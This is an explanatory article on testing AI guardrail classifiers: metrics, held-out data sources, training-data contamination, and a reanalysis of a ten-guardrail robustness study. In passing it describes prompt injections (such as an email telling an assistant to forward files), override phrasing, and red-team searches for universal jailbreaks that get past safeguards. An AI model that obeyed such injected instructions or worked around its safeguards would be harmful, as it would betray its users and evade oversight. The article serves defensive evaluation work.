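# Why testing an AI guardrail on one public and one synthetic dataset can mislead

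## Guardrails and how they are usually tested

A guardrail is a classifier, separate from the main AI model, that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe so that the system around it can block the unsafe ones. A prompt is the text that a user or a program sends to the model. Companies that build products on language models add guardrails because a model's own safety training does not stop every harmful answer. Builders often test a guardrail on a public dataset of prompts, which anyone can download, and a small synthetic dataset, which a language model wrote for the test. Researchers disagree about how well a good score on those two datasets predicts performance on prompts from other sources.

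### From text to block

A guardrail uses a classifier to score text and blocks any text that scores above a threshold the operator chose in advance. The score is usually between 0 and 1, and is higher the more the text resembles what the classifier learned to treat as unsafe. In Meta's documentation for Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small open guardrail, a harmless greeting scores 0.001 and a prompt telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions scores 1.000. Almost any threshold separates those two, but the choice matters for prompts that score in between. A prompt that scores 0.6 would be blocked at the threshold of 0.5 in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces the guardrail LLaDA-Guard, but allowed at the threshold of 0.7 in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection.

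Some guardrails return only a label. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a small language model that takes a prompt and, optionally, an image, an answer and a custom safety policy. It returns one safety label for the prompt and another for the answer, if there is one. The operator has no threshold to adjust unless the probability behind the label is also available.

A guardrail can check text before the main model runs, after it runs, or both. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and comparison of guardrails against jailbreaks, describes a guardrail as a function that either allows or blocks text. If it blocks the text, the user gets a stock refusal instead of the model's answer. An attack on such a system succeeds only if the guardrail allows the text and the main model also produces the harmful content. Testing the guardrail alone measures only whether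 it allows the text.

### What a guardrail may have to catch

A harmful request is a plain request for content that the policy forbids, such as instructions for building a bomb. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model ignore its safety training, often to get the same forbidden content. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in a prompt, or in text that a model reads, to divert the model from its task. For example, an AI assistant summarising an inbox might read an email containing an instruction to forward the user's files.

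These categories overlap, but a guardrail built for one can correctly allow a prompt that belongs to another. The bomb question is harmful but contains no trick, while a line on a web page that tells a shopping assistant to recommend one brand is a trick that a content policy would not forbid. Under the model card for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the larger version of Meta's guardrail, a prompt is malicious if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful or the attack is likely to work. By that rule, the bomb question is benign, and the shopping line is malicious if it explicitly attempts to override the assistant's instructions. A guardrail for harmful content would instead flag the bomb question and allow the shopping line.

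### What a test set contains

Each prompt in a test set is labelled safe or unsafe under a labelling policy, which defines what counts as unsafe. A guardrail's score measures how closely its decisions match those labels.

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, describes three ways of making guardrail datasets. People can collect and label prompts by hand, select prompts from real conversations, partly with software that picks out the examples most worth labelling, or have a language model generate the prompts. Public datasets are made in all three ways, so a dataset can be both public (available to anyone) and synthetic (written by a language model).

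To make a synthetic dataset, a builder typically gives a language model some expert-written examples for each category of risk and has it write variations. Each prompt's first label comes from the instruction used to generate it, so a prompt written as an example of self-harm content is labeled unsafe. Ilin and colleagues regard such labels as weak and clean the data afterwards. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, instead has seven language models vote on each test prompt in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), the paper presenting its guardrail for AI agents. A label needs at least four votes.

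### The usual metrics, worked out on 200 prompts

Suppose a test set holds 200 prompts, 50 unsafe and 150 safe. Its prevalence, the share of prompts that are unsafe, is 25%. The guardrail in this invented example gives only four different scores, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Score | Unsafe prompts | Safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 105 |
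| Total | 50 | 150 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the guardrail flags the 40 unsafe and 15 safe prompts in the top two rows. It misses 10 unsafe prompts and passes 135 safe ones. With the threshold at 0.8, it flags only the top row.

| Metric | Meaning | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of unsafe prompts that it flags | 40/50 = 0.80 | 30/50 = 0.60 |
| False-positive rate | Share of safe prompts that it flags by mistake | 15/150 = 0.10 | 3/150 = 0.02 |
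| Precision | Share of flagged prompts that are in fact unsafe | 40/55 = 0.73 | 30/33 = 0.91 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 80/105 = 0.76 | 60/83 = 0.72 |

Some testers report specificity, the share of safe prompts the guardrail lets through. It equals 1 minus the false-positive rate, and is 0.90 at the lower threshold and 0.98 at the higher one.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In counts, this equals 2 × unsafe prompts caught / (2 × unsafe prompts caught + false alarms + misses). At the threshold of 0.5, the guardrail caught 40 unsafe prompts, with 15 false alarms and 10 misses, so its F1 is 80/105, or 0.76. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. A guardrail that flagged all 200 prompts would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 50/200 = 0.25. Their ordinary average is 0.63, but the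 F1 is only 0.40.

AUC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a random safe one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 50 × 150 = 7,500 pairs of one unsafe and one safe prompt. Each of the 30 unsafe prompts at 0.9 scores higher than 147 safe prompts and ties with 3, which makes 148.5 points, or 4,455 for all 30. The same calculation gives 10 × (135 + 6) = 1,410 for the 10 unsafe prompts at 0.7, 6 × (105 + 15) = 720 for the 6 at 0.4, and 4 × 52.5 = 210 for the 4 at 0.1. The total is 6,795 points, so the AUC is 6,795/7,500, or about 0.91.

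Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut false alarms from 15 to 3 and let 10 more unsafe prompts through, but did not change the AUC. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) distinguishes how well a guardrail ranks prompts from which prompts it blocks under a limit on false alarms. A common compromise is to fix the false-positive rate and report the recall at that rate. Meta uses a rate of 1%. At 2%, the invented guardrail has a recall of 0.60. *Safety Reconstructed* reports both F1 at a fixed threshold and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds.

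### Known and unknown sources

None of these formulas includes a prompt's source, meaning the dataset or collection process that produced it. A tester can hold prompts back from training in two different ways.

The simpler way is to split one dataset, train on the larger part and test on the rest. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes three versions of a guardrail, each trained on one public dataset, with test prompts from the same three datasets. A version trained on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts, has not seen the prompts in ToxicChat's test part, but they come from users of the same chatbot and were labeled by the same project. A classifier can benefit from any quirk of wording that the two parts share.

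The other way is to keep whole sources out of development. Akinrele and Gowda pooled three public datasets and split the pool into training, validation and test sets. They then built three more test sets from datasets outside the pool, and used no prompts from these to design features, fit or choose models, or tune thresholds. The restriction on thresholds is easy to overlook, but a tester who adjusts the threshold on a new source has already used that source to build the guardrail.

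Ant Group's test shows that the boundary is not always clear. Its main benchmarks, with about 93,000 samples, come from the same four-stage process as the guardrail's training data, but the company used different templates and removed near-copies of training examples, so these are new prompts from a known source. The company built a further benchmark by taking 562 prompts from five public datasets on the security of AI agents and expanding them to 3,435 by machine translation. The original wording came from outside the company, but Ant Group kept only prompts whose risk matched its own list of categories, and the same seven models voted on the category labels, so the labelling policy was still its own.

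Whether a source is unknown also depends on the guardrail. One of the three versions above was trained on ToxicChat, while *Safety Reconstructed* uses it as part of a held-out test for LLaDA-Guard.

### The two-set test

In the usual two-set test, the public dataset lets readers compare guardrails when several builders report F1 on the same prompts with the same labels. Akinrele and Gowda give a second reason for using public data, and for using no synthetic prompts: a researcher who generates attacks may build in personal assumptions about how attackers phrase them.

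The synthetic dataset covers the builder's own use, which a public dataset may not cover at all. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes this problem at the bank JPMorgan Chase. A financial chatbot needs different topic limits from a creative-writing assistant, and a bank's customer-service bot may have to refuse requests for financial advice, which no general dataset would label unsafe. Such a product's logs contain many harmless queries but few violations, and human labelling is expensive. A language model can write the missing violations in an afternoon. But Lakara and colleagues used synthetic prompts only for training and validation. They tested on real queries with human labels, 581 for a prompt-injection guardrail and 200 for an off-topic one, to avoid rewarding a guardrail for recognising synthetic text.

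Other builders put the synthetic prompts into the test itself. *Beyond Pattern Matching* combines five public datasets, totaling 1,939 samples, with a new synthetic set of 80 prompts built from templates to represent injections hidden in documents. Each prompt in the synthetic set changes accuracy on that set by 1.25 percentage points. An earlier paper, Gangavarapu's *Enhancing Guardrails for Safe and Secure Healthcare AI* (2024), also paired public and synthetic data, using Med-HALT, a public dataset for detecting invented medical facts, and 16,000 synthetic records. That study scored a medical model together with its guardrails, mostly on factual errors, so its figures do not measure the performance of a prompt classifier on its own.

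### A public comparison: the Artificial Analysis benchmark

Tests on public datasets have become more elaborate. In 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis compared guardrails from several makers on three open datasets and published the method and results in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. The datasets are WildGuardTest, from the research institute AI2; ToxicChat, from the research group LMSYS; and XSTest, which academic researchers wrote by hand. XSTest contains many hard benign prompts, which are harmless prompts with words or themes typical of harmful ones.

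| Dataset | Prompts scored | Origin | Labels and make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | Part synthetic, part human-written | Harmful or harmless prompt; also labels for answers and refusals |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Real prompts to a public chatbot demo | Human labels for toxicity and jailbreaking; about 7% toxic |
| XSTest | 450 | Hand-written | 250 safe prompts, 200 unsafe |

Each guardrail classified all 7,232 prompts. Artificial Analysis calculates an F1 score for each of the three datasets and uses their unweighted average as the main score, so that ToxicChat, with 70% of the prompts, does not dominate. As a result, XSTest accounts for a third of the score with only 6% of the prompts. Artificial Analysis also shows recall and specificity separately, because two guardrails with the same F1 can make opposite kinds of mistake. It converts every output to safe or unsafe, so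 it reports only one operating point per guardrail and no AUC.

Instructions varied among the guardrails. Some received the bare prompt, and others received it inside a template from their maker. A third group needs a policy from the operator, so Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy for each input format and used it unchanged on all three datasets, although each dataset has its own labelling rules. As an exploratory baseline, the company also tested two general-purpose language models with a short classifier instruction. It measured speed separately on 450 of the prompts, sending one request at a time.

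Artificial Analysis tested the guardrails on prompts only and left the answer field empty, although it notes that checking answers can catch harmful replies to innocent-looking requests. It made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron guardrails are among those tested, and states that it carried out the analysis independently. AI2 made both WildGuardTest, which was used in the comparison, and WildGuard, one of the guardrails ranked.

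## Four views of what a test on two datasets shows

Researchers hold roughly four views of what a guardrail's scores on one public and one synthetic dataset show. Some builders consider the scores enough for a first decision about the guardrail. Critics ask for one of three further tests: datasets from sources new to the guardrail, many more datasets with agreed labels, or attacks by people who adapt to the guardrail. The views overlap, and several papers take more than one.

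### Two datasets are enough for a first decision

A builder has to choose a guardrail before launch, when the product has no users and therefore no logs. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), working at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, argue that builders often cannot collect real data at this stage. Their guardrail detects off-topic prompts, such as a request for computer code sent to a healthcare chatbot. They described the task in words, listed difficult cases and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write more than two million examples. Each example pairs a user's prompt with a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the chatbot.

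Chua and colleagues tested the guardrail on about 17,000 synthetic pairs that they had held back, and on public collections of jailbreaks and harmful requests. They gave each public prompt a random system prompt from the synthetic set, reasoning that a harmful request is off-topic for almost any specialised chatbot. They warn that real use might differ significantly from the synthetic data, and they propose retraining once real prompts arrive.

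Real examples stay scarce even after launch. In *Backprompting*, Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) at IBM, which makes guardrails, point out that only a few companies have large collections of real prompts and answers, and that these companies keep them private. Privacy rules and the sensitivity of the data make the shortage worse in healthcare and finance. A company could collect real attacks by launching with no guardrail, but that would expose its users to the harm it wants to prevent.

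General benchmarks also miss much of what a particular product has to block. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), also from GovTech, gives three reasons public benchmarks often do not suit a real product: the categories differ from the organisation's own list of risks, models may have seen the prompts in training, and the attacks may not resemble what users try. For example, a government chatbot has to stay out of politics, while a biology tutor has to answer medical questions that other chatbots should refuse.

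Goh and colleagues wrote 1,600 basic prompts for their own set of risks and used attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. They ran these on two whole chatbots, not on a guardrail alone. They think such a test gives a rough idea of how well an application withstands simple attacks by an average user, and that a perfect score does not mean zero risk. A test on two datasets can support a similarly limited claim.

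Medicine and banking show why builders want their own prompts. Gangavarapu's 2024 healthcare paper starts from the problem that general guardrails filter toxic content but do not fully check whether medical statements are true. Its synthetic records include 14,000 that test for seven kinds of faulty medical content, such as invented drugs, and 2,000 jailbreak attempts. The paper does not argue that one public and one synthetic dataset are enough in general.

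JPMorgan's *Fence* also addresses the scarcity of specialised data, but it does not use the two-set test. Lakara and colleagues had one language model write unsafe prompts from real harmless queries and a written definition of the rule. A second model guessed which of two prompts was real and explained its guess, and an optimiser used the explanations to make the next batch more realistic. When the researchers let the second model's instructions change as well, it drifted from separating real from synthetic prompts to separating safe from harmful ones. Both tasks had the same answers, because every real prompt was harmless and every synthetic one unsafe. A guardrail trained on such data could make the opposite mistake and learn to flag synthetic text, so Lakara and colleagues tested only on real queries. They say their method still needs validation on external benchmarks.

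Uber's test is the closest recent match to the two-set design. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) say that public benchmarks for AI agents don't label whether a message falls within the job a company gave its agent. They therefore built a test of 2,180 messages, with 104 from AgentHarm, a public set of harmful requests to agents, and 2,076 of their own, most of which came from a language model or from templates. They chose a model from a different family than the guardrail's, so that they would not test the guardrail on its own model's output. They also reused valid requests to one agent as violations for another, such as a flight booking request sent to a banking agent instead of a travel agent.

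The labels in Uber's test come from the same list of permitted requests that the guardrail enforces, so the score measures how well the guardrail follows the policy, not whether the policy is correct. Pal and colleagues also revised the list after studying the guardrail's errors on the benchmark, though they report a separate held-out check of the improvement. Beyond this benchmark, they compared candidate models on queries that represented production traffic, and their design includes a period when the guardrail checks live traffic without blocking anything.

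### Only an unseen source shows generalisation

A guardrail can score well on both datasets without being tested on anything unlike its training data. Its developers may have trained it on the public dataset, and the synthetic test may come from the same language model and instructions as the training data. Researchers who hold this view accept a score as evidence of generalisation only if the developers used no data from the test's source.

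*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) makes the argument in detail. Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. A classifier trained on a jailbreak collection and an archive of office emails can score well by recognising emails, and testing it on more emails from the same archive will not expose the mistake. Fomin's remedy is the leave-one-dataset-out test. With datasets A, B and C, the tester trains on A and B and tests on C, then repeats this with B and with A left out. Researchers in other areas of machine learning already used this method. Fomin applied it to prompt attacks and found lower AUCs than in ordinary tests.

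A company that buys a finished guardrail cannot retrain it and may not know what its maker trained it on, but it can still test the guardrail on new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared the accuracy of ten guardrails on public prompts and on 145 prompts newly written for the study. Young argues that generalisation, not overall accuracy, should be the main measure of a guardrail, because contamination may inflate public scores. New prompts avoid that problem, but they can also be harder than the public ones, so a lower score on them does not prove contamination.

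Akinrele and Gowda, who kept three test sets separate from their training pool, show that "unseen" can mean several things. One set combines attacks with harmless prompts designed to look like attacks. Another is larger and balanced but has no such harmless prompts. A guardrail could pass one and fail the other. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on prompt-injection detectors, likewise uses each dataset to test something different: direct injections, instructions hidden in documents, role-play jailbreaks, or harmless prompts with suspicious words. It also describes an evaluation of the product Gate AI that removed duplicates across datasets and used the same threshold for all of them. That design tests whether the threshold, as well as the ranking, carries over between datasets.

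Leaving out one dataset at a time requires a training run for each, so a test over 17 datasets takes 17 runs. This is easy for the small classifiers Fomin used but takes a lot of compute for a guardrail with billions of parameters. Each left-out dataset is also one that somebody chose to publish, and it may look nothing like the prompts a bank's chatbot receives.

### More datasets and agreed labels

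Bassani and Sanchez (2024) make a different complaint in *GuardBench*, that guardrail research has no standard benchmark, so readers can hardly compare results across papers. Their benchmark, built at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, combines 40 safety datasets with software that runs the same evaluation on every guardrail. It adds prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. Guardrail makers now cite GuardBench in their publicity. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's guardrails held six of the top ten places.

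One reason to test on many datasets is that a peculiar one then has less effect on the average. In an unweighted average, each dataset counts for half the score if there are two, and 2.5% if there are 40. Separate scores also show how much results vary. In *Attack Atlas* (2024), Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, most of them at IBM, ran guardrails on 19 datasets, and one detector caught 24% of the attacks in one dataset and 97% in another. A builder who had tested on only one of those two would have misjudged how well the detector worked on the other.

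Rawat and colleagues found that prompts within a dataset resemble one another far more than they resemble prompts in other datasets. In one dataset, many attacks open with almost the same phrase, so a classifier can learn that phrase instead of the attack. They therefore sort attacks by style: direct instructions, encoded text, social manipulation, overlong context and specially constructed strings. A tester can use the list to see which styles a dataset lacks.

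*Attack Atlas* recommends matching the datasets and attack styles to the application and concentrating on attacks that are both likely and severe, rather than testing everything. For example, a question about bombs may be legitimate in software for a defence organisation. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) later tested guardrails on another broad compilation and separately analysed their performance on data from outside the training distribution.

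Extra datasets help less if their labels conflict. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a guardrail of that name, warns that datasets and guardrails often define safety categories incompatibly, which makes comparisons by category unreliable. If one dataset labels a question about drug doses unsafe and another labels it safe, no guardrail can score perfectly on both. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) therefore relabels nine datasets under one scheme of 15 categories.

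A shared scheme makes scores comparable, but it may not match any particular company's policy. *GuardSet-X* (2025) instead bases its benchmark on safety policies for several domains, which partly answers the builders' complaint that general benchmarks miss their field. A single average also can't determine which errors matter more. Artificial Analysis, which applies the same idea on a smaller scale by comparing guardrails on three datasets, says the right balance between missed harm and blocked safe content depends on the product. Relabelling also can't prevent guardrail makers from downloading public datasets and training on them, however many a benchmark contains.

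### Only attackers and live use can settle it

Unlike a fixed dataset, an attacker can try another prompt when one fails. NIST, the US standards institute, argues that security evaluations have to keep changing because real adversaries look for new attacks and tailor them to particular defences. It considers competitions in which people attack real systems a key way to measure how well defences withstand attack. According to Fomin's summary, Nasr and colleagues (2025) got past twelve recent defences with attacks that adapted to them, and argued that fixed tests overstate robustness. Fomin considers that criticism complementary to the leave-one-dataset-out test, which measures the effect of changing the data source without an adversary.

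FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, put part of this approach into practice in July 2026 with a public ranking of AI models' safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreak methods into 67 components and recombined them into attacks on four leading models. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The ranking is based on the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

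Timm and colleagues adapted most of the published attacks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have patched prompts that circulate widely. For the same reason, a guardrail that scores well on a downloaded dataset may block the published wording but miss the same idea in new words. Expert-guided search also found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search in the two weaker models. The experts mostly exploited weak points that random search had already exposed, so the automated test located the weaknesses but understated how many attacks could use them.

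FAR.AI's ranking only partly meets the demand for tests with determined attackers. It tests a model together with all its safeguards, so it doesn't score a guardrail separately. Its first version also leaves out attacks that adjust to the target's replies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The tests can reveal a weakness, but a model that passes may still have weaknesses they missed.

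Developers can test a guardrail on live traffic instead of inventing test cases. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail in production whose developers judge it mainly on real traffic for six new threats. They add a few harmless cases where the traffic contains too few, and they keep the examples that start each round of training out of the test. As a secondary check, they use six public benchmarks to see whether an update has damaged the guardrail's general performance.

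Neither method suits every builder. Expert attackers are expensive, and what they find depends on their skill and time. Many products also face attackers less determined than these experts, and Rawat and colleagues note that real attackers tend to use simple methods that need few resources. A product has no live traffic before launch. After launch, the operator can see what the guardrail blocked, but does not learn which harmful prompts it allowed until somebody reviews the logs or reports the damage.

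### Where the views part

The disagreement is over four testable questions. The table gives the answers each group's arguments imply, though few of the researchers state them as predictions.

| Question | Two datasets suffice at first | Hold out whole sources | More datasets, agreed labels | Attackers and live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a public score carry over to new prompts? | Roughly, for common misuse; the builder's own prompts cover the rest | Often not; the score falls on unseen sources | An average over many datasets carries over better than one score | Not against people who adapt |
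| Do datasets agree on what is harmful? | No, so the builder should apply its own policy | Enough for a label learned on some datasets to apply to another | Not yet; relabelling can fix much of the conflict | The question matters less than whether an attack gets real harmful help |
| Can synthetic prompts replace real ones? | Yes, until real ones arrive | Only with caution, since they may carry their makers' assumptions | As one source among many | For known attacks, but not for new ones |
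| Do test error rates hold in use? | Roughly, with checks after launch | More nearly, if the threshold also passes on unseen sources | Only if the datasets match the application | No; operators have to keep measuring |

For the first question, the ranking of the guardrails matters as well as the size of any drop in score. If every guardrail lost ten points on new prompts, the public score would still identify the best one, which may be enough for a first decision. If the ranking changed, a builder who relied on the public score would choose the wrong guardrail.

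Conflicting labels make a low score on any unseen dataset hard to interpret. The guardrail may have failed to recognise harm, or it may have correctly applied a different definition of harm. Relabelling the prompts under one policy can distinguish these cases, because if the low score disappears, the labels caused it.

Whether synthetic text can stand in for real text may depend on what the guardrail checks. A guardrail that checks a model's answers also processes machine-written text in production, so Cheng and colleagues consider synthetic text closer to production data than the human-curated text in public datasets. This argument does not cover chatbot prompts, which come mostly from people. A direct test would score several guardrails on real and synthetic prompts under the same policy and check whether the guardrails rank in the same order on both sets.

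A guardrail's error rates in use depend on who sends the prompts and how that changes. An internal tool with a stable group of employees may keep error rates close to those in its test, but a public chatbot's may differ more because people who find a prompt that gets past the guardrail can share and reuse it. To check whether error rates still match the test, an operator has to label a sample of live prompts at intervals, including prompts that the guardrail allowed.

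## Whether a high score on public prompts carries over to new ones

Young compared ten open guardrails from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and AI2. All ten were less accurate on new prompts than on public ones, and the one that scored highest on the public prompts dropped the most. Two studies from 2026 found prompt-injection detectors that did very well on one test and failed another almost completely. The cause of these drops is harder to establish, because the new prompts differed from the old ones in other ways too.

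### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

The public prompts in Young's test came from four datasets. JailbreakBench contains plain harmful requests and harmless counterparts, TrustAIRLab and jackhhao are collections of jailbreaks, and OpenAssistant contains ordinary conversations. Young labeled 135 of the 145 new prompts harmful and 10 harmless. Most of the new prompts place a questionable request in a professional setting, such as academic research or corporate security. Young ran each guardrail once on each prompt, and a rule-based parser turned the output into "refuse" or "allow".

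The rows of the dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, not the stated 1,445. The harmful prompts match the stated 935, but the harmless ones add up to 610 instead of 510. A later table of errors lists only 100 JailbreakBench prompts, so JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts were probably not tested. The published accuracies also fit a test of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. On those counts, the public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts.

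The first two columns of figures below show the published accuracies, the share of all prompts, harmful or not, that the guardrail classified correctly. The last two show recall calculated from the published totals.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Implied recall, public | Implied recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
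| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The ranking changed as well as the scores. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse order. It is calculated from the squared difference between each guardrail's two ranks. Qwen3Guard-8B ranked first on public prompts and fifth on new ones, so it contributes 16. The squares for all nine guardrails add up to 108, which gives a correlation of 1 − 6 × 108 / (9 × 80) = 0.10. A builder who knew only the accuracy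 on public prompts could have predicted almost nothing about the order on new ones.

Nine guardrails is a small sample, though, and adding a tenth raises the correlation to about 0.35. The tenth, a community version of LlamaGuard-7B, is missing from the table. Its overall accuracy is 38.0%, and a bar chart in the paper shows a fall of about 31 points, which puts it last on both sets.

### Class balance, and guardrails near chance

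Young treats a small fall in score as a merit and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better choices where new attacks are likely. But a guardrail that guessed at random would score about 50% on both sets and show no fall. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B comes close to that, since it caught about half of the harmful prompts in either set and classified only 66% of the harmless ones correctly. A useless guardrail that flagged every prompt would have scored higher than it on the public prompts, with 800 of 1,300 correct (61.5%), and higher than all ten guardrails on the new prompts, with 135 of 145 correct (93.1%).

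Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also seems to have had trouble with the format of the test. It flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, and the parser found no verdict for the rest. Some of these outputs replied to the prompt as a chatbot would, sometimes with the harmful content itself. Granite-Guardian did this in 11.1% of cases and Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6%. Accuracy also depended on the instructions around the prompt. Across seven templates, the accuracy of ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while that of Qwen3Guard-8B varied by one point. A different template could therefore have changed the rankings in the middle of the table.

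Accuracy also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Harmless prompts make up 38% of the public set and 7% of the new one. A lenient guardrail gets most of its correct answers on harmless prompts, so its accuracy falls when there are few of them. Recall is the share of harmful prompts caught, so a change in the mix can't explain a drop in it. The published totals are enough to estimate it to within a few points. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 1,183 public and 49 new prompts correctly, including 465 of the 510 harmless prompts across both sets. On the new set, it caught 39 of the 135 harmful prompts if it was right about all 10 harmless ones, and 49 if it was wrong about all 10. Its recall therefore fell from about 90% on the public set to between 29% and 36% on the new one.

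Class balance may explain all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop in accuracy. It detected harmful prompts poorly in both sets, catching 21–22% of the public ones and 19–27% of the new ones. The guardrails with large losses in recall were those that did well on the public prompts and two from the middle of the table, ShieldGemma-2B and Nemotron-Safety-8B.

The ranking also changes less when measured by recall. The rank correlation is about 0.57, not 0.10, if each guardrail treated the 10 new harmless prompts as it treated harmless prompts in general. But recall is biased towards guardrails that flag too much. LlamaGuard-3-1B ranks first on the new prompts by either measure, but it misclassified 36% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3% for its larger counterpart. This weakens Young's suggestion that smaller models may generalise better.

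### Did the guardrails see the public prompts in training?

Contamination would explain the remaining drops in score, because a guardrail that had learned the public prompts and their labels would score well on them even if it could not recognise harm in new ones. Young favours this explanation but says the study cannot prove it.

Test prompts do sometimes end up in a guardrail's training data. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Polish, reports that the classifier's training data contained 899 of the 900 prompts in the test part of PL-Guard, a public Polish benchmark, and 765 of the 900 in an adversarial version. Someone had added the test files as training sources, and the developers noticed only when they checked the data source by source. They excluded both benchmarks from their results.

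The same mistake could easily have happened with the jailbreaks in the TrustAIRLab set. They come from a collection of 1,405 prompts that researchers gathered from Reddit, Discord and other sites. *BingoGuard* (2025) and *JavelinGuard* (2025) describe using that collection to train two guardrails, though neither is among the ten Young tested. *AttentionDefense* (2025) calls the collection's prompts well known and a first check for many safeguards. The closest evidence about one of the ten is in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026), a paper from the company that makes the guardrail of that name. It flags NVIDIA's Nemotron guardrail for leakage because the guardrail's training data partly derives from Aegis-2.0, a public dataset, and overlaps that dataset's test portion. But Young did not test on Aegis-2.0. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes 1.19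 million training samples, some with human labels and some synthetic, but this does not settle whether the public jailbreaks are among them.

Finding test prompts in the training data also doesn't show how much they raised the score. Oblakov and colleagues report that their own guardrail missed only 4 of 4,417 Russian prompt injections, and that at least 27.1% of those prompts also appear in its training data. Even if the guardrail had memorised all of these, it still caught nearly all of the other 3,200 or so. Exact copies therefore cannot explain the score, but near-copies might, and a scan for exact copies would have missed them.

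Young's error rates are also evidence against contamination as a general explanation. On average, the ten guardrails misjudged 57% of the TrustAIRLab jailbreaks and 55% of the jackhhao ones. Guardrails that had memorised those prompts would have done better. At least seven of the ten guardrails failed on each of 291 prompts. Only 145 prompts were new, so at least 146 of the 291 were public. Contamination could still have helped the three leading guardrails, which did well on the public jailbreaks and matter most to a buyer.

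### Harder prompts and disputed labels

The new prompts also differed in kind from the plain requests in JailbreakBench. On JailbreakBench, the guardrails' error rates ranged from 9% to 28% depending on the category. On the two largest groups of new prompts, which put requests in corporate and research settings, the error rates were 97% and 77%. Error rates on the public jailbreaks, which are not new but do disguise the request, fell between those on JailbreakBench and those on the two new groups. One would expect this order if disguise makes a prompt hard, whether or not it has been published.

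Young wrote the new prompts to show that guardrails detect sophisticated attacks less often than overt ones, and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed. The set is also small, but its margin of error of about 8 points is far too little to explain a 57-point fall. The result shows that these guardrails miss many prompts of the kinds Young chose, but not how they would do on new prompts in general, which would include plain ones.

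Some of the misses may be disagreements over what counts as harmful. The new set includes a group of borderline questions, and the error table counts allowing one of them as a miss. One example asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another comes from an apprentice locksmith asking how lockpicking works. Many builders would want a chatbot to answer both. Young's annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.89, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is complete agreement. This shows that they applied the same rule, but the guardrails' makers may have trained the guardrails on a different one. Annotators usually agree less about whether prompts are harmful. In *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), the three annotators who labelled each test prompt for AI2's guardrail reached a kappa of only 0.55 on that question.

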